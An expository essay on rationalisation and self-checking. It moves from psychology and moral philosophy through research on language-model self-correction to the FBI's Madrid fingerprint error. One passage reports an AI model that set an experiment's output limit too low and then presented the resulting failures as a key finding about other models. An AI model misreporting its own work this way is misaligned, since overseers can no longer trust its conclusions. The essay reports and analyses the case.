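Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object that habits rarely contain anything to recover. A person who turns on the light whenever she enters a room already believes that the switch works and already wants to see. If she does it where a baby is asleep, she says she forgot about the baby rather than inventing a reason. Cushman had already conceded that the light switch offers nothing new to learn, but he replies that reward can build a habit without the person forming a belief about why it works. His better example is a tennis player who habitually runs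 to the net after serving. When she explains that she wants to win the point while her opponent is off balance, she may be putting this aim into words for the first time, and she can then plan around it. The objection therefore narrows his theory to habits whose purpose the person has forgotten or never knew.

His main example of a social norm is also disputable. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of it toxic. Cushman writes that most mothers obey simply because it is the custom, and that a mother who rationalised her obedience might correctly conclude that the food is dangerous. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the mothers in the original study told interviewers that the food was risky. If they already knew this, they didn't need to learn it by rationalising. But they may have reached the belief by rationalising the custom,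 and interviews held years after they learned it can't show whether the belief or the obedience came first.

Walter Veit and colleagues, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but ask which part is fictional. On their view, a person who reliably avoids snakes already has something like a belief that they are dangerous, because she behaves much as someone with that belief would. When she puts it into words, she misdescribes the mechanism but correctly describes a pattern in her behaviour. This makes her explanation easier to test than a pure invention. If she also recoils from garden hoses, "I avoid dangerous animals" does not describe the pattern. Cushman's reply focuses on a more radical claim he finds in their commentary and others, that people never reason from beliefs and desires but only talk as if they did. Against this, he cites experiments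 in which people predict the consequences of their options and choose accordingly.

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, question whether adopting the invented beliefs improves decisions. In their example, a mixture of impulses leads a man to walk his dog along the road instead of the river, and he decides that he must be afraid of the river. The next day, the new fear adds to the original impulses, so he avoids the river more strongly than his fear can explain. He rationalises again, and the fear grows until the river terrifies him, because he keeps counting the same evidence. He could stop if he remembered that the fear came from the impulses, but a successful rationalisation has replaced that memory with a different story.

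Stanford and colleagues add that rationalisation can make beliefs less accurate. In their earlier research, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. Such beliefs fit a person's moral views better than they fit the facts. They suggest rationalisation is useful because someone whose beliefs and actions fit together is more predictable, and so a more attractive partner for cooperation. Cushman welcomes this as a further use of rationalisation, but it is a different kind of use, because an explanation can make its author predictable without being true.

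Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann consider much of the theory an open empirical question. They ask how often people rationalise their actions, whether the invented reasons guide later decisions, and whether people who rationalise do better as a result. In an experiment that Uhlmann and colleagues published in 2009, the race of the people to be sacrificed in a moral dilemma influenced which general principle participants endorsed. Participants then applied that principle to a second dilemma with victims of another race, so a principle they had chosen partly because of race guided their later decision. Tierney and Uhlmann also cite evidence that people who rationalise their hiring decisions discriminate more between men and women.

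Cushman responds by distinguishing self-serving rationalisation, which makes a person look good and tends to damage her reasoning, from self-benefitting rationalisation, which extracts information and tends to improve it. He argues that psychologists have mostly studied situations with no information to extract. His theory predicts the tiny changes in ratings in the holiday destination experiment, because people should have learned almost nothing from a blind choice.

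This fairly explains the small effects, but it also means those experiments give little support to the beneficial kind. A better test would reward people for avoiding certain patterns until they did so without knowing why, then ask half of them to explain their choices. If those who explained did better on a new problem that the habit did not cover, explaining would have helped them extract something useful. Even then, a person would find it hard to tell which kind she was engaged in. Jason D'Cruz describes a man who hides his growing credit card debt from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. This may feel to him like an insight into his own motives.

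### Reasons meant for other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly to change other people's minds through argument. If they are right, a person who thinks only of points in her own favour is using reasoning for what it evolved to do. Her one-sidedness does little harm as long as other people evaluate her arguments. Each person can argue for a different answer, and the group can keep whichever survives criticism, even if none of its members is impartial.

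In the bat-and-ball problem, a feeling that the ball costs 5 cents will not persuade anyone, but other people can check the sum that supports it. Wim De Neys suggests in his commentary that this is why people put effort into justifying answers that are already correct.

Sacha Altay and Mercier think this account competes with Cushman's. If people rationalised to improve their own decisions, an audience should make little difference, but experiments have found that people are less inclined to rationalise private actions. Having to give reasons can also make decisions worse. In a 1989 study, people who had to justify a choice were more swayed by logically irrelevant factors, apparently because the resulting choice was easier to defend. In a 2000 study, asking for reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. Both groups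 moved towards what their own culture would approve of. These results support the idea that people aim their reasons at an audience. They also show that when an audience rewards acceptable reasons, people will supply them whether or not their decisions are good.

Mercier and Sperber's account therefore needs critics who are able and willing to check. Take again the person who can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Suppose that three critics may examine each case. They never reject a good one, and a critic who examines a bad one has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that a case has survived should then believe the following:

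| What the critics do | False claims that survive | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 90% | 51% |
| Each checks one case in ten, independently | 77% | 55% |
| All check, but they miss the same flaws | 45% | 68% |
| All check and find flaws independently | 11% | 89% |

Able critics help little if they seldom bother to object, and several who think alike help no more than one would. People can be unwilling to criticise for social reasons. Rebekah Gelpi and colleagues argue in their commentary that people gain a sense of belonging from sharing their group's beliefs, so they can benefit from ignoring evidence that would set them apart. An arguer can't easily make up for missing critics by checking her own case, because people judge their own arguments more leniently than those of others.

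Criticism may also help the listeners without helping the speaker. In what Ellis and Schwitzgebel call open exchange, the reason a person states is the one that sustains her belief, so refuting it can change her mind. But if Ana blames the release because of a hunch, and a colleague shows her that the change to the memory code was harmless, she will cite last spring's crash instead. Everyone else in the room learns that one argument for blaming the release fails, but Ana remains as confident as before.

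### A proof found after the theorem

Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it. Suppose one of them notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. She guesses that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², looks only for ways to show that she is right, and soon finds one. The formula holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1², and going from *n*² to (*n* + 1)² adds 2*n* + 1, which is the next odd number.

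A mathematician may believe a theorem on a hunch and prove it later. Reichenbach distinguished between discovering an idea and justifying it, and her hunch belongs to the discovery and the proof to the justification. Her hope that the theorem is true can't affect whether each step of the proof follows from the one before.

Asking for a proof tests a conclusion even when the conclusion came first, because a false conclusion has no valid proof. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number from 0 to 39, but when *n* is 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A mathematician who had checked only the first forty cases might well guess that the formula always gives a prime. She could write persuasively about those cases, but she could not find a valid proof, however much she wanted one.

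### Principles fitted to moral judgements

Moral philosophers also look for reasons after reaching a verdict. Using a method called reflective equilibrium, they compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles, then adjust both until the two are consistent. Much of this work concerns runaway trolleys. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a man into its path. People generally judge Push worse. The Doctrine of the Double Effect would explain why, because it holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

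A philosopher who adopts the doctrine because it fits her verdicts is doing roughly what a scientist does when she builds a theory to fit known data. That can be sound if the data are reliable. But experiments have shown that ordinary people's verdicts depend on which case they see first, which is morally irrelevant. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the expertise defence, the reply that experimenters had tested laypeople almost exclusively, so their results did not show that trained philosophers' judgements were equally unreliable.

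Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people. It also seemed to affect their principles. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% later endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. Each person rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Averaged over everyone, Switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from slightly good to slightly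 bad. Push barely changed, at 5.5 and 5.2. As a result, 24% of people gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first.

The order of the cases influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced the others. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people took about twice as long, but order influenced them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or a stable opinion about them, were no less influenced. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. That was a larger shift than among other philosophers, though the difference may be due to chance.

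The evidence about principles is much weaker. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, so the earlier gap did not reappear. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. Philosophers' views about harming someone face to face did depend on whether they had seen Push or Drop. But Push involves physical contact and Drop does not, so a philosopher might reasonably learn something about personal harm from one that she would not learn from the other, whereas she can't learn anything of that sort from the order of two cases.

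The distinction between discovery and justification explains why the mathematician is better justified. Her hunch suggested the theorem, but the proof supports it independently. A philosopher's verdicts suggest her principle and are also her main evidence for it, so asking where they came from is not a genetic fallacy. If she judges Switch harshly only because she saw Push first, a principle that rests on this judgement loses its support. The agreement between principle and verdict can't restore that support, because she adjusted them until they agreed. The woman who recoiled from a snake is in a similar position, since her instinct both suggested her belief and is her only evidence for it, but she can check the belief with a zoologist.

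Philosophers have no equivalent of the zoologist, but they can make their principles easier to refute. A philosopher could apply her principle to cases she had not considered when she adopted it, then compare the results with the verdicts of people who don't know the principle and see the cases in different orders. A mismatch would count against the principle. If the results match, the principle fits judgements that don't depend on order, though people can agree on a stable moral judgement and still be wrong.

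## Why checking one's own work often fails

Rereading her own argument is much easier for a philosopher than finding other people and testing her principle against their verdicts. Rereading will catch slips, such as a dropped minus sign, but it is poor at catching mistakes that come from her beliefs, because she still holds those beliefs on the second reading. Someone who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will get 54 every time she repeats the multiplication. If she adds up seven eights instead, she gets 56 and knows that something is wrong.

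Ana could go over her explanation of the server crash for an hour and find no mistakes, because she would be reading the same logs with the same ideas about how the release uses memory, and perhaps still assuming that a full disk would have set off an alarm. If Ben looks for the cause before he hears her theory, he makes an independent check, meaning one made without access to the answer or justification being checked. He can't copy her mistakes, but he could still make the same ones on his own, and if he also relies on the alarm, neither of them will look at the disk.

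### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose that an answer is wrong 20% of the time. A checker who misses 30% of errors leaves 6% of all answers wrong and undetected (0.2 × 0.3). One who misses 90%, because he has the same blind spots as the author, leaves 18%. If neither ever rejects a right answer, the figures are:

| Check | Errors missed | Answers wrong and undetected | Chance that an approved answer is wrong |
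|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| One independent checker | 30% | 6% | 7% |
| Two independent checkers whose misses are unrelated | 9% | 1.8% | 2% |
| One checker with the author's blind spots | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| The same checker again | 90% | 18% | 18% |

Approval from a checker who shares the writer's blind spots is almost no evidence that the work is correct, and a repeat check adds nothing if it misses the same errors.

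Real checkers also reject right answers. When an author changes her answers after a review, the effect on her accuracy is:

change = (share wrong × share of those corrected) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

With 20% of answers wrong, correcting 30% of them gains six points. Spoiling 7.5% of the right ones loses all six.

### People judging their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used choice blindness to test whether people would accept their own arguments if they thought somebody else had written them. In the study, 237 Americans answered five short logic problems, choosing from five options each time and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and what looked like another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the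 reminder showed an answer they had not given, and their real answer and argument were presented as the other participant's.

None of the 108 people in the main analysis reported noticing the trick, and 56% of them rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% for arguments supporting wrong answers and 41% for arguments supporting right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, started by asking for a quick answer to each problem. People then wrote an argument for it and could revise it before the swap took place. This is how the 86 people who did not notice the swap did on the problem in question:

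| Stage | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Quick answer | 53% |
| After writing an argument for it | 43% |
| After judging that argument as someone else's | 64% |

Writing arguments for their answers did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. While writing, they abandoned 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. When their own arguments were later presented as someone else's, they rejected 43% of the arguments for right answers and 69% of the arguments for wrong ones.

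The overall rejection rates probably exaggerate how critical people were. Anyone who kept the answer shown on screen as hers counted as rejecting her own argument, even if she had barely read it. Keeping the displayed answer by default can't explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. But the false reminder showed the right answer to those who had answered wrongly, and some may have recognised it as right without finding the flaw in their own argument.

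About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, though most of that half could not identify the problem where it happened. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine report on the research, says that those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems. The results therefore describe the less attentive half, and a sceptic could say that these people had not thought much about their arguments either time.

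It is also unclear whether authorship made the difference, because the trick led people to think both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with it. Trouche and colleagues stress disagreement, since earlier research had found that people examine an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that supports this explanation, in which people gave similar ratings to equally strong arguments whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. If disagreement is what matters, Ana gains little by showing her explanation to a colleague who already blames the release.

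### Errors in a model's own reply

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran a similar comparison on language models. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts the user wrote and which parts are its own. Tsui placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected it to 2 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when it appeared in the model's own reply.

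Tsui measures the difference like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the share of its accuracy that it loses when the error to be corrected is its own rather than the user's. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's, and 20% of the time when it was its own, would have a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models not trained to reason at length, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025. These models plainly had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but failed to use it when the errors were their own.

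Their training seems to explain much of this. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the texts that developers use to teach models to answer questions. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut the blind spot of a small Llama model by 76%. The model improved on mathematics problems too, although nearly all the examples were about other subjects.

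Adding the word "Wait" after the error was an even simpler remedy, and reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% with no training. It raised the share of errors in its own replies that DeepSeek-V3 recovered from, from 57% to 90%, about the same as for its reasoning counterpart, R1. Tsui also got two small models to correct more of their own errors by shifting their internal activity away from the pattern for "my own reply" and towards the pattern for "the user's message". "Wait" hardly moved the models in that direction, so it appears to work differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a later attempt at a mathematical explanation, notes that none of the methods that improve self-correction explain why producing a token should make its error harder to detect.

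People and models both scrutinised the same words better when the words seemed to come from someone else, but the likely causes differ. Polished training texts account for much of the models' failure, whereas Trouche and colleagues suggest that people can be lazy about their own arguments because whoever they are talking to will object. The experiments also differed, since Trouche and colleagues gave people a rival answer to defend and Tsui gave the models none. Having a chance to reconsider when they wrote their arguments did not help people, while a single word was enough to make many models correct themselves.

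Tsui planted the errors in the main experiment, so they were not the models' own. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had made unprompted and put them in a user's message, the models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum for how many of its own errors a model had the knowledge to catch. As checkers, the models missed 89% to 96% of the errors, which is about as bad as the checker in the table with the author's blind spots, even though the errors were now presented as someone else's. The models might have caught more if they had been explicitly asked to look for mistakes.

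### From self-correction to trained reasoning

Several early papers reported that language models improved their answers when asked to criticise and revise them. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore kept every right answer and retried only the wrong ones, so its score could hardly fall. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

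Huang and colleagues then removed the help and asked the model to review its answer, find problems with it and write an improved one, twice over. Its accuracy fell to 74.7%. It had corrected 7.6% of all the answers, almost a third of those it first got wrong, and changed 8.8% from right to wrong, about one in nine of those it first got right. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89%. The wording may have contributed, because a request to find problems implies that there are some.

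These models had been trained to answer questions but not to revise their answers. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a model on its second attempts at mathematics problems. Before this training, making a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Developers of reasoning models went further and rewarded long chains of thought that ended in right answers, regardless of any corrections along the way. Training now depended on knowing which answers were right, which is the outside feedback that Huang and colleagues had removed.

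von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, compared the generations on a test devised by Gladys Tyen and colleagues, in which a model has to find the first mistake in a written chain of thought. GPT-4 is from 2023 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, is from 2025:

| Type of problem | GPT-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17% | 89% |
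| Logical deduction | 41% | 83% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44% | 91% |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 62% | 92% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 64% |

Finding a mistake is harder to separate from authorship when the mistake is one's own, so von Recum and colleagues also interfered with reasoning while it was under way. They took 600 competition mathematics problems that nine open reasoning models could all solve, cut each chain of thought at one of five points, and inserted text before the model continued. Some insertions were harmless, such as a correct step by another model. Others were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The researchers generated eight continuations each time and counted a success if at least five reached the right answer.

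Most models succeeded nearly every time, and the smallest did worst. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, when they could reason between those steps. One model read that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives a particular result, wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

Such expressions of doubt seem to matter. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning and became much more common after an insertion. When another model rewrote the reasoning so far in smoother prose with the same content, the share fell to about 7%. The original model then continued in the same confident style, often wrote much less, and lost more accuracy than after any other change.

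This is progress since 2023, but the experiment's design makes recovery easier in two ways. First, every model could already solve every problem, so the results do not show what happens when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. Second, a non-reasoning model wrote the inserted errors, and the reasoning models may have been reacting partly to its unfamiliar style, which their own mistakes would not have. They sometimes wrote "Wait" after its correct steps too, before deciding that those steps were fine.

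### First attempts at open-ended work

Competition problems have a definite answer that a model can check by reaching it another way. Much ordinary work has no such answer, and the newest models still check their own work poorly there. The research group Epoch AI tested them on tasks from its own office, graded by the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

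A mistake in an experiment's setup can survive into its conclusions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so that 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Rereading the results would not have exposed the mistake, because the numbers were accurate. GPT-6 Astra would have had to test the limit it had chosen, for instance by raising it and repeating a few of the failed runs.

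A model can prefer its own work without being attached to it. In the same round, Claude Fable 5.1 made a graph too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. If the model crowded the graph because it rates completeness above clarity, it will apply the same standard when it compares the two graphs and prefer its own. Asking it to be more critical would not change that standard.

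### Separating the checker from the author

Researchers have tried to weaken the link between an answer and its check in several ways. One of the earliest, chain-of-verification, keeps a single model but hides its draft from it. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
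3. It answers those questions without the draft in view.
4. It compares the new answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Suppose a user asks a model for politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton. To check the draft, the model generates a question about where Clinton was born. It is more likely to answer Chicago if the draft is out of view, because the draft implies New York. It can then remove her from the list.

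The researchers tested this on Llama 65B, which is very weak by current standards. On list questions of this kind, the share of correct entries rose from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong entries per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct entries also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, so the check removed about a third of the correct entries.

They also had the model write short biographies, which allowed them to compare versions of the method:

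| Method | Statements supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% |
| Questions answered separately, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft added about three points here, less than writing the questions at all or making the comparison explicit did. Part of the gain came from the corrected biographies containing about a quarter fewer facts.

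A user can also have the whole answer checked in a fresh context, by opening a new conversation and supplying the question and answer without the reasoning or any earlier discussion. This should work well when the earlier text caused the error, as with most of the snowballing claims that Zhang and colleagues tested. Tsui's figures for unprompted errors suggest that it should work badly when the model has a false belief, because the model will have the same belief in the new conversation.

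Giving the work to a different model may help with that, provided the other model is good enough. Von Recum and colleagues damaged one model's chain of thought and had another continue it. These are the shares of problems on which the continuing model recovered:

| Who continued the reasoning | Started by R1-1.5B | Started by R1-Llama-8B | Started by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, the weakest | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
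| R1-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B, the strongest | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Which model continued the reasoning mattered far more than which had started it. The two larger models did slightly better with their own reasoning than with another model's, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that switching models helps in itself, although switching to a stronger model does. However, all the models could already solve these problems, so a different model's knowledge could add little.

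In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and another, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was right. The first model wrote a hundred solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a model thirty times as large. But accuracy began to fall when they generated more than about 400 solutions per problem, because the larger sets contained more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rated highly. For the same reason, a persuasive argument is weak evidence if someone picked it from twenty attempts.

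Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek applied a similar division to written proofs in 2025. They noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go often labelled it correct when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. They had trained the verifier on proofs graded by human experts, but it could still predict the right grade while reporting flaws that did not exist, so they trained another model to check the reported flaws. The average quality score of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but those scores came from the model trained to check them. Such a chain of models relies on the experts' grades to keep its judgements accurate.

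Models that divide the work still make related errors, because developers train them on much the same text with similar methods. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would give about 33%. Some of the agreement may reflect tempting options or errors in the answer key, which would make unrelated models agree too. But larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when from different companies.

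Checking one model's answers against another's can miss many more errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions, and a user accepts an answer only when they agree. If their errors were unrelated, the second model would repeat the first one's wrong answer about 7% of the time, leaving undetected errors on 1.3% of all questions. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same option in 60% of those cases, it will repeat 30% of the first one's errors. Undetected errors then rise to 6% of all questions, more than four times as many.

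Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models judging other models gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own. The fact that two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that one can independently check the other. A better test is to collect a few hundred answers from the model being checked that an outside source, such as a proof-checking program or an expert, has found to be wrong, and count how many the checker accepts.

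## Fixing the test or the judgement before the explanation arrives

A user who tests a checker on answers that an outside source has already found to be wrong knows the right results before the checker produces an explanation. People can do something similar by deciding what would count against a conclusion before they look at the evidence, or by recording their own judgement before they see somebody else's answer or the case for it. Before replaying the night's traffic, Ana could have written down that she would drop her theory if the old version of the software crashed within an hour. Ben could have written down what he suspected before Ana told him about the release.

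Fixing the test in advance matters because a test loses most of its value if the person running it can reinterpret a bad result. In the earlier figures, 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones passed a test, so a pass raised belief from 50% to 95%. Suppose that whenever a claim fails, Ana has a 50% chance of finding some fault in the test and counting the result as a pass. Then 97.5% of true claims and 52.5% of false ones will pass, and a pass will raise belief only to 65%.

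### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and asked other countries to help identify the fingerprints on it. Eight days after the attack, the FBI's laboratory attributed one to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents watched him around the clock, secretly searched his home and office, and arrested him on 6 May. He said the print was not his. He had been in jail for two weeks when the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

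The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Fingerprint examiners compare the points where a ridge in the skin ends or splits in two. Terry Green, the first examiner, marked seven such points on the Madrid print before he had seen any suspect's prints. A computer then searched databases covering more than 47 million people and listed the 20 closest candidates. Mayfield, whose prints the FBI had kept from an arrest in his teens, came fourth.

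Ten points on the Madrid print agreed in position and direction with points on both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, which is extremely unusual for two different people. But the program returns the most similar prints it finds, so a search through millions can produce a confusingly close one even when the right person is not in the database, as happened here. A reader who sees only the best of twenty arguments has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

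Green then started to read features of Mayfield's print into the Madrid print. He changed five of his seven original markings to fit Mayfield better, for example by turning three splits into ridge endings. Once the Office of the Inspector General had Daoud's prints, it found that Green's first reading had been right in four of the five cases. Green also marked five new points in faint or blurred areas, which brought his total to 15. None of the five exists on Daoud's finger. A rule requiring 12 points, which many experts consider a safe minimum, would probably not have stopped him, because he had found some of his points by looking at Mayfield's print.

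An examiner told the inspectors that he routinely disregarded his first markings when he compared two prints, so he never had to explain why they had been wrong. The FBI did not require examiners to record what they had seen before the comparison.

Green and his unit chief, Michael Wieners, also relied on tiny details such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. None of these matched Daoud. Wieners had been especially impressed by a pair of dots, which appeared in one of Mayfield's prints but not in another taken on the same day. The examiners counted such details in favour of a match when they agreed with Mayfield's print, and apparently blamed the poor quality of the impression when they didn't.

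Under the FBI's rules, a single difference ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it, so the examiners had to explain the larger differences. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger, and they decided that it came from a second touch, perhaps by someone else. But the ridges continued smoothly across the gap between that part and the rest of the print, and the pressure was the same on both sides. Two points that were 1.52 millimetres apart on the Madrid print were 1.09 millimetres apart on Mayfield's. Green attributed such differences to slippage, although some distances were too long and others in the same direction were too short.

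The inspectors listed 15 differences. They thought each explanation for a difference was plausible on its own, but that there were too many to support a match the FBI had called 100% certain. Each extra explanation lowered the chance that all of them were right.

Three other people endorsed the match, but all of them knew that Green had already made it, so none of their checks was independent in the sense used here. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, formally verified the match. Wieners reviewed it and later admitted that his respect for the other two had biased him. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, confirmed it on 19 May, the same day that the Spanish police told the FBI about Daoud.

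It is less certain that knowing the answer caused them to agree. An international panel of experts called the later examinations "tainted", but the Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the procedure had biased Massey, who declined to be interviewed and had left no record of his reasoning. It also noted that Moses had no reason to fear contradicting a colleague. That is a good argument against pressure from colleagues, but a weaker one against the influence of knowing the result, since Moses described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The prints were also similar enough to mislead someone who didn't know the earlier result, and the Spanish examiners rejected the identification despite knowing that the FBI had made it.

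The Spanish rejection of the match reached the FBI on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest. Two days later the laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident". It had not found out why the Spanish disagreed, or given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. By then the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist. They had not known this when they made the match, but Wieners conceded that they might have re-examined it more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

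### Looking at the evidence before the suspect

Forensic scientists can prevent this kind of backward reading by changing the order in which an analyst sees things. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a procedure for DNA samples, which are often hard to interpret because they are damaged or contain DNA from several people:

1. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample and records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, and whether the test may have missed anything.
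2. She writes down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. She sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and updates her record.
4. She calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population.
5. Only then does she see the suspect's profile.

A case manager, who knows about the suspect's history or any confession, decides what to test and keeps this background from the examiner. Laboratories can work this way, because they already do when they have a sample and no suspect.

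In a published reply, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with the aim but objected that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so nobody would know whether the procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum read the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited as proof of bias in other forensic fields and found that several had tested only students. Two had tested fingerprint experts (five in one and six in the other), and misleading information had mostly pushed the experts away from declaring a match. These criticisms of the evidence are fair, but they are weaker as reasons to let an analyst see the suspect's profile first, since she gains little from seeing it early.

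Later research measured how much fingerprint examiners change their minds. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, gave 170 working examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software made them mark the crime-scene print before it displayed the other one, and recorded every later change. This is how often they added or deleted at least one ridge point:

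| Examiner's conclusion | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 90.3% | (one case) |
| Inconclusive | 55.8% | 23.3% |
| No match | 40.8% | 28.1% |

Every examiner made such changes, and most of the changes were probably harmless. Of the 1,696 matches, 1,695 were correct. Even when examiners did not declare a match, they changed more if the prints came from the same finger, which suggests that the second print often drew their attention to real features. Other examiners who reviewed a sample of the changes found most of them reasonable, but occasionally saw a marking that nobody could have made without looking at the second print.

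The one false match was the most extreme case in the study. The examiner had marked 17 points on the crime-scene print, then deleted 16 of them, moved the remaining one and added 13 new ones. Ten other examiners saw the same pair, and none declared a match. Extensive changes to the marked points are therefore a useful warning sign, though one error isn't enough to estimate how often they would be a false alarm. The same examiner had kept none of the original points in 16 of 22 comparisons.

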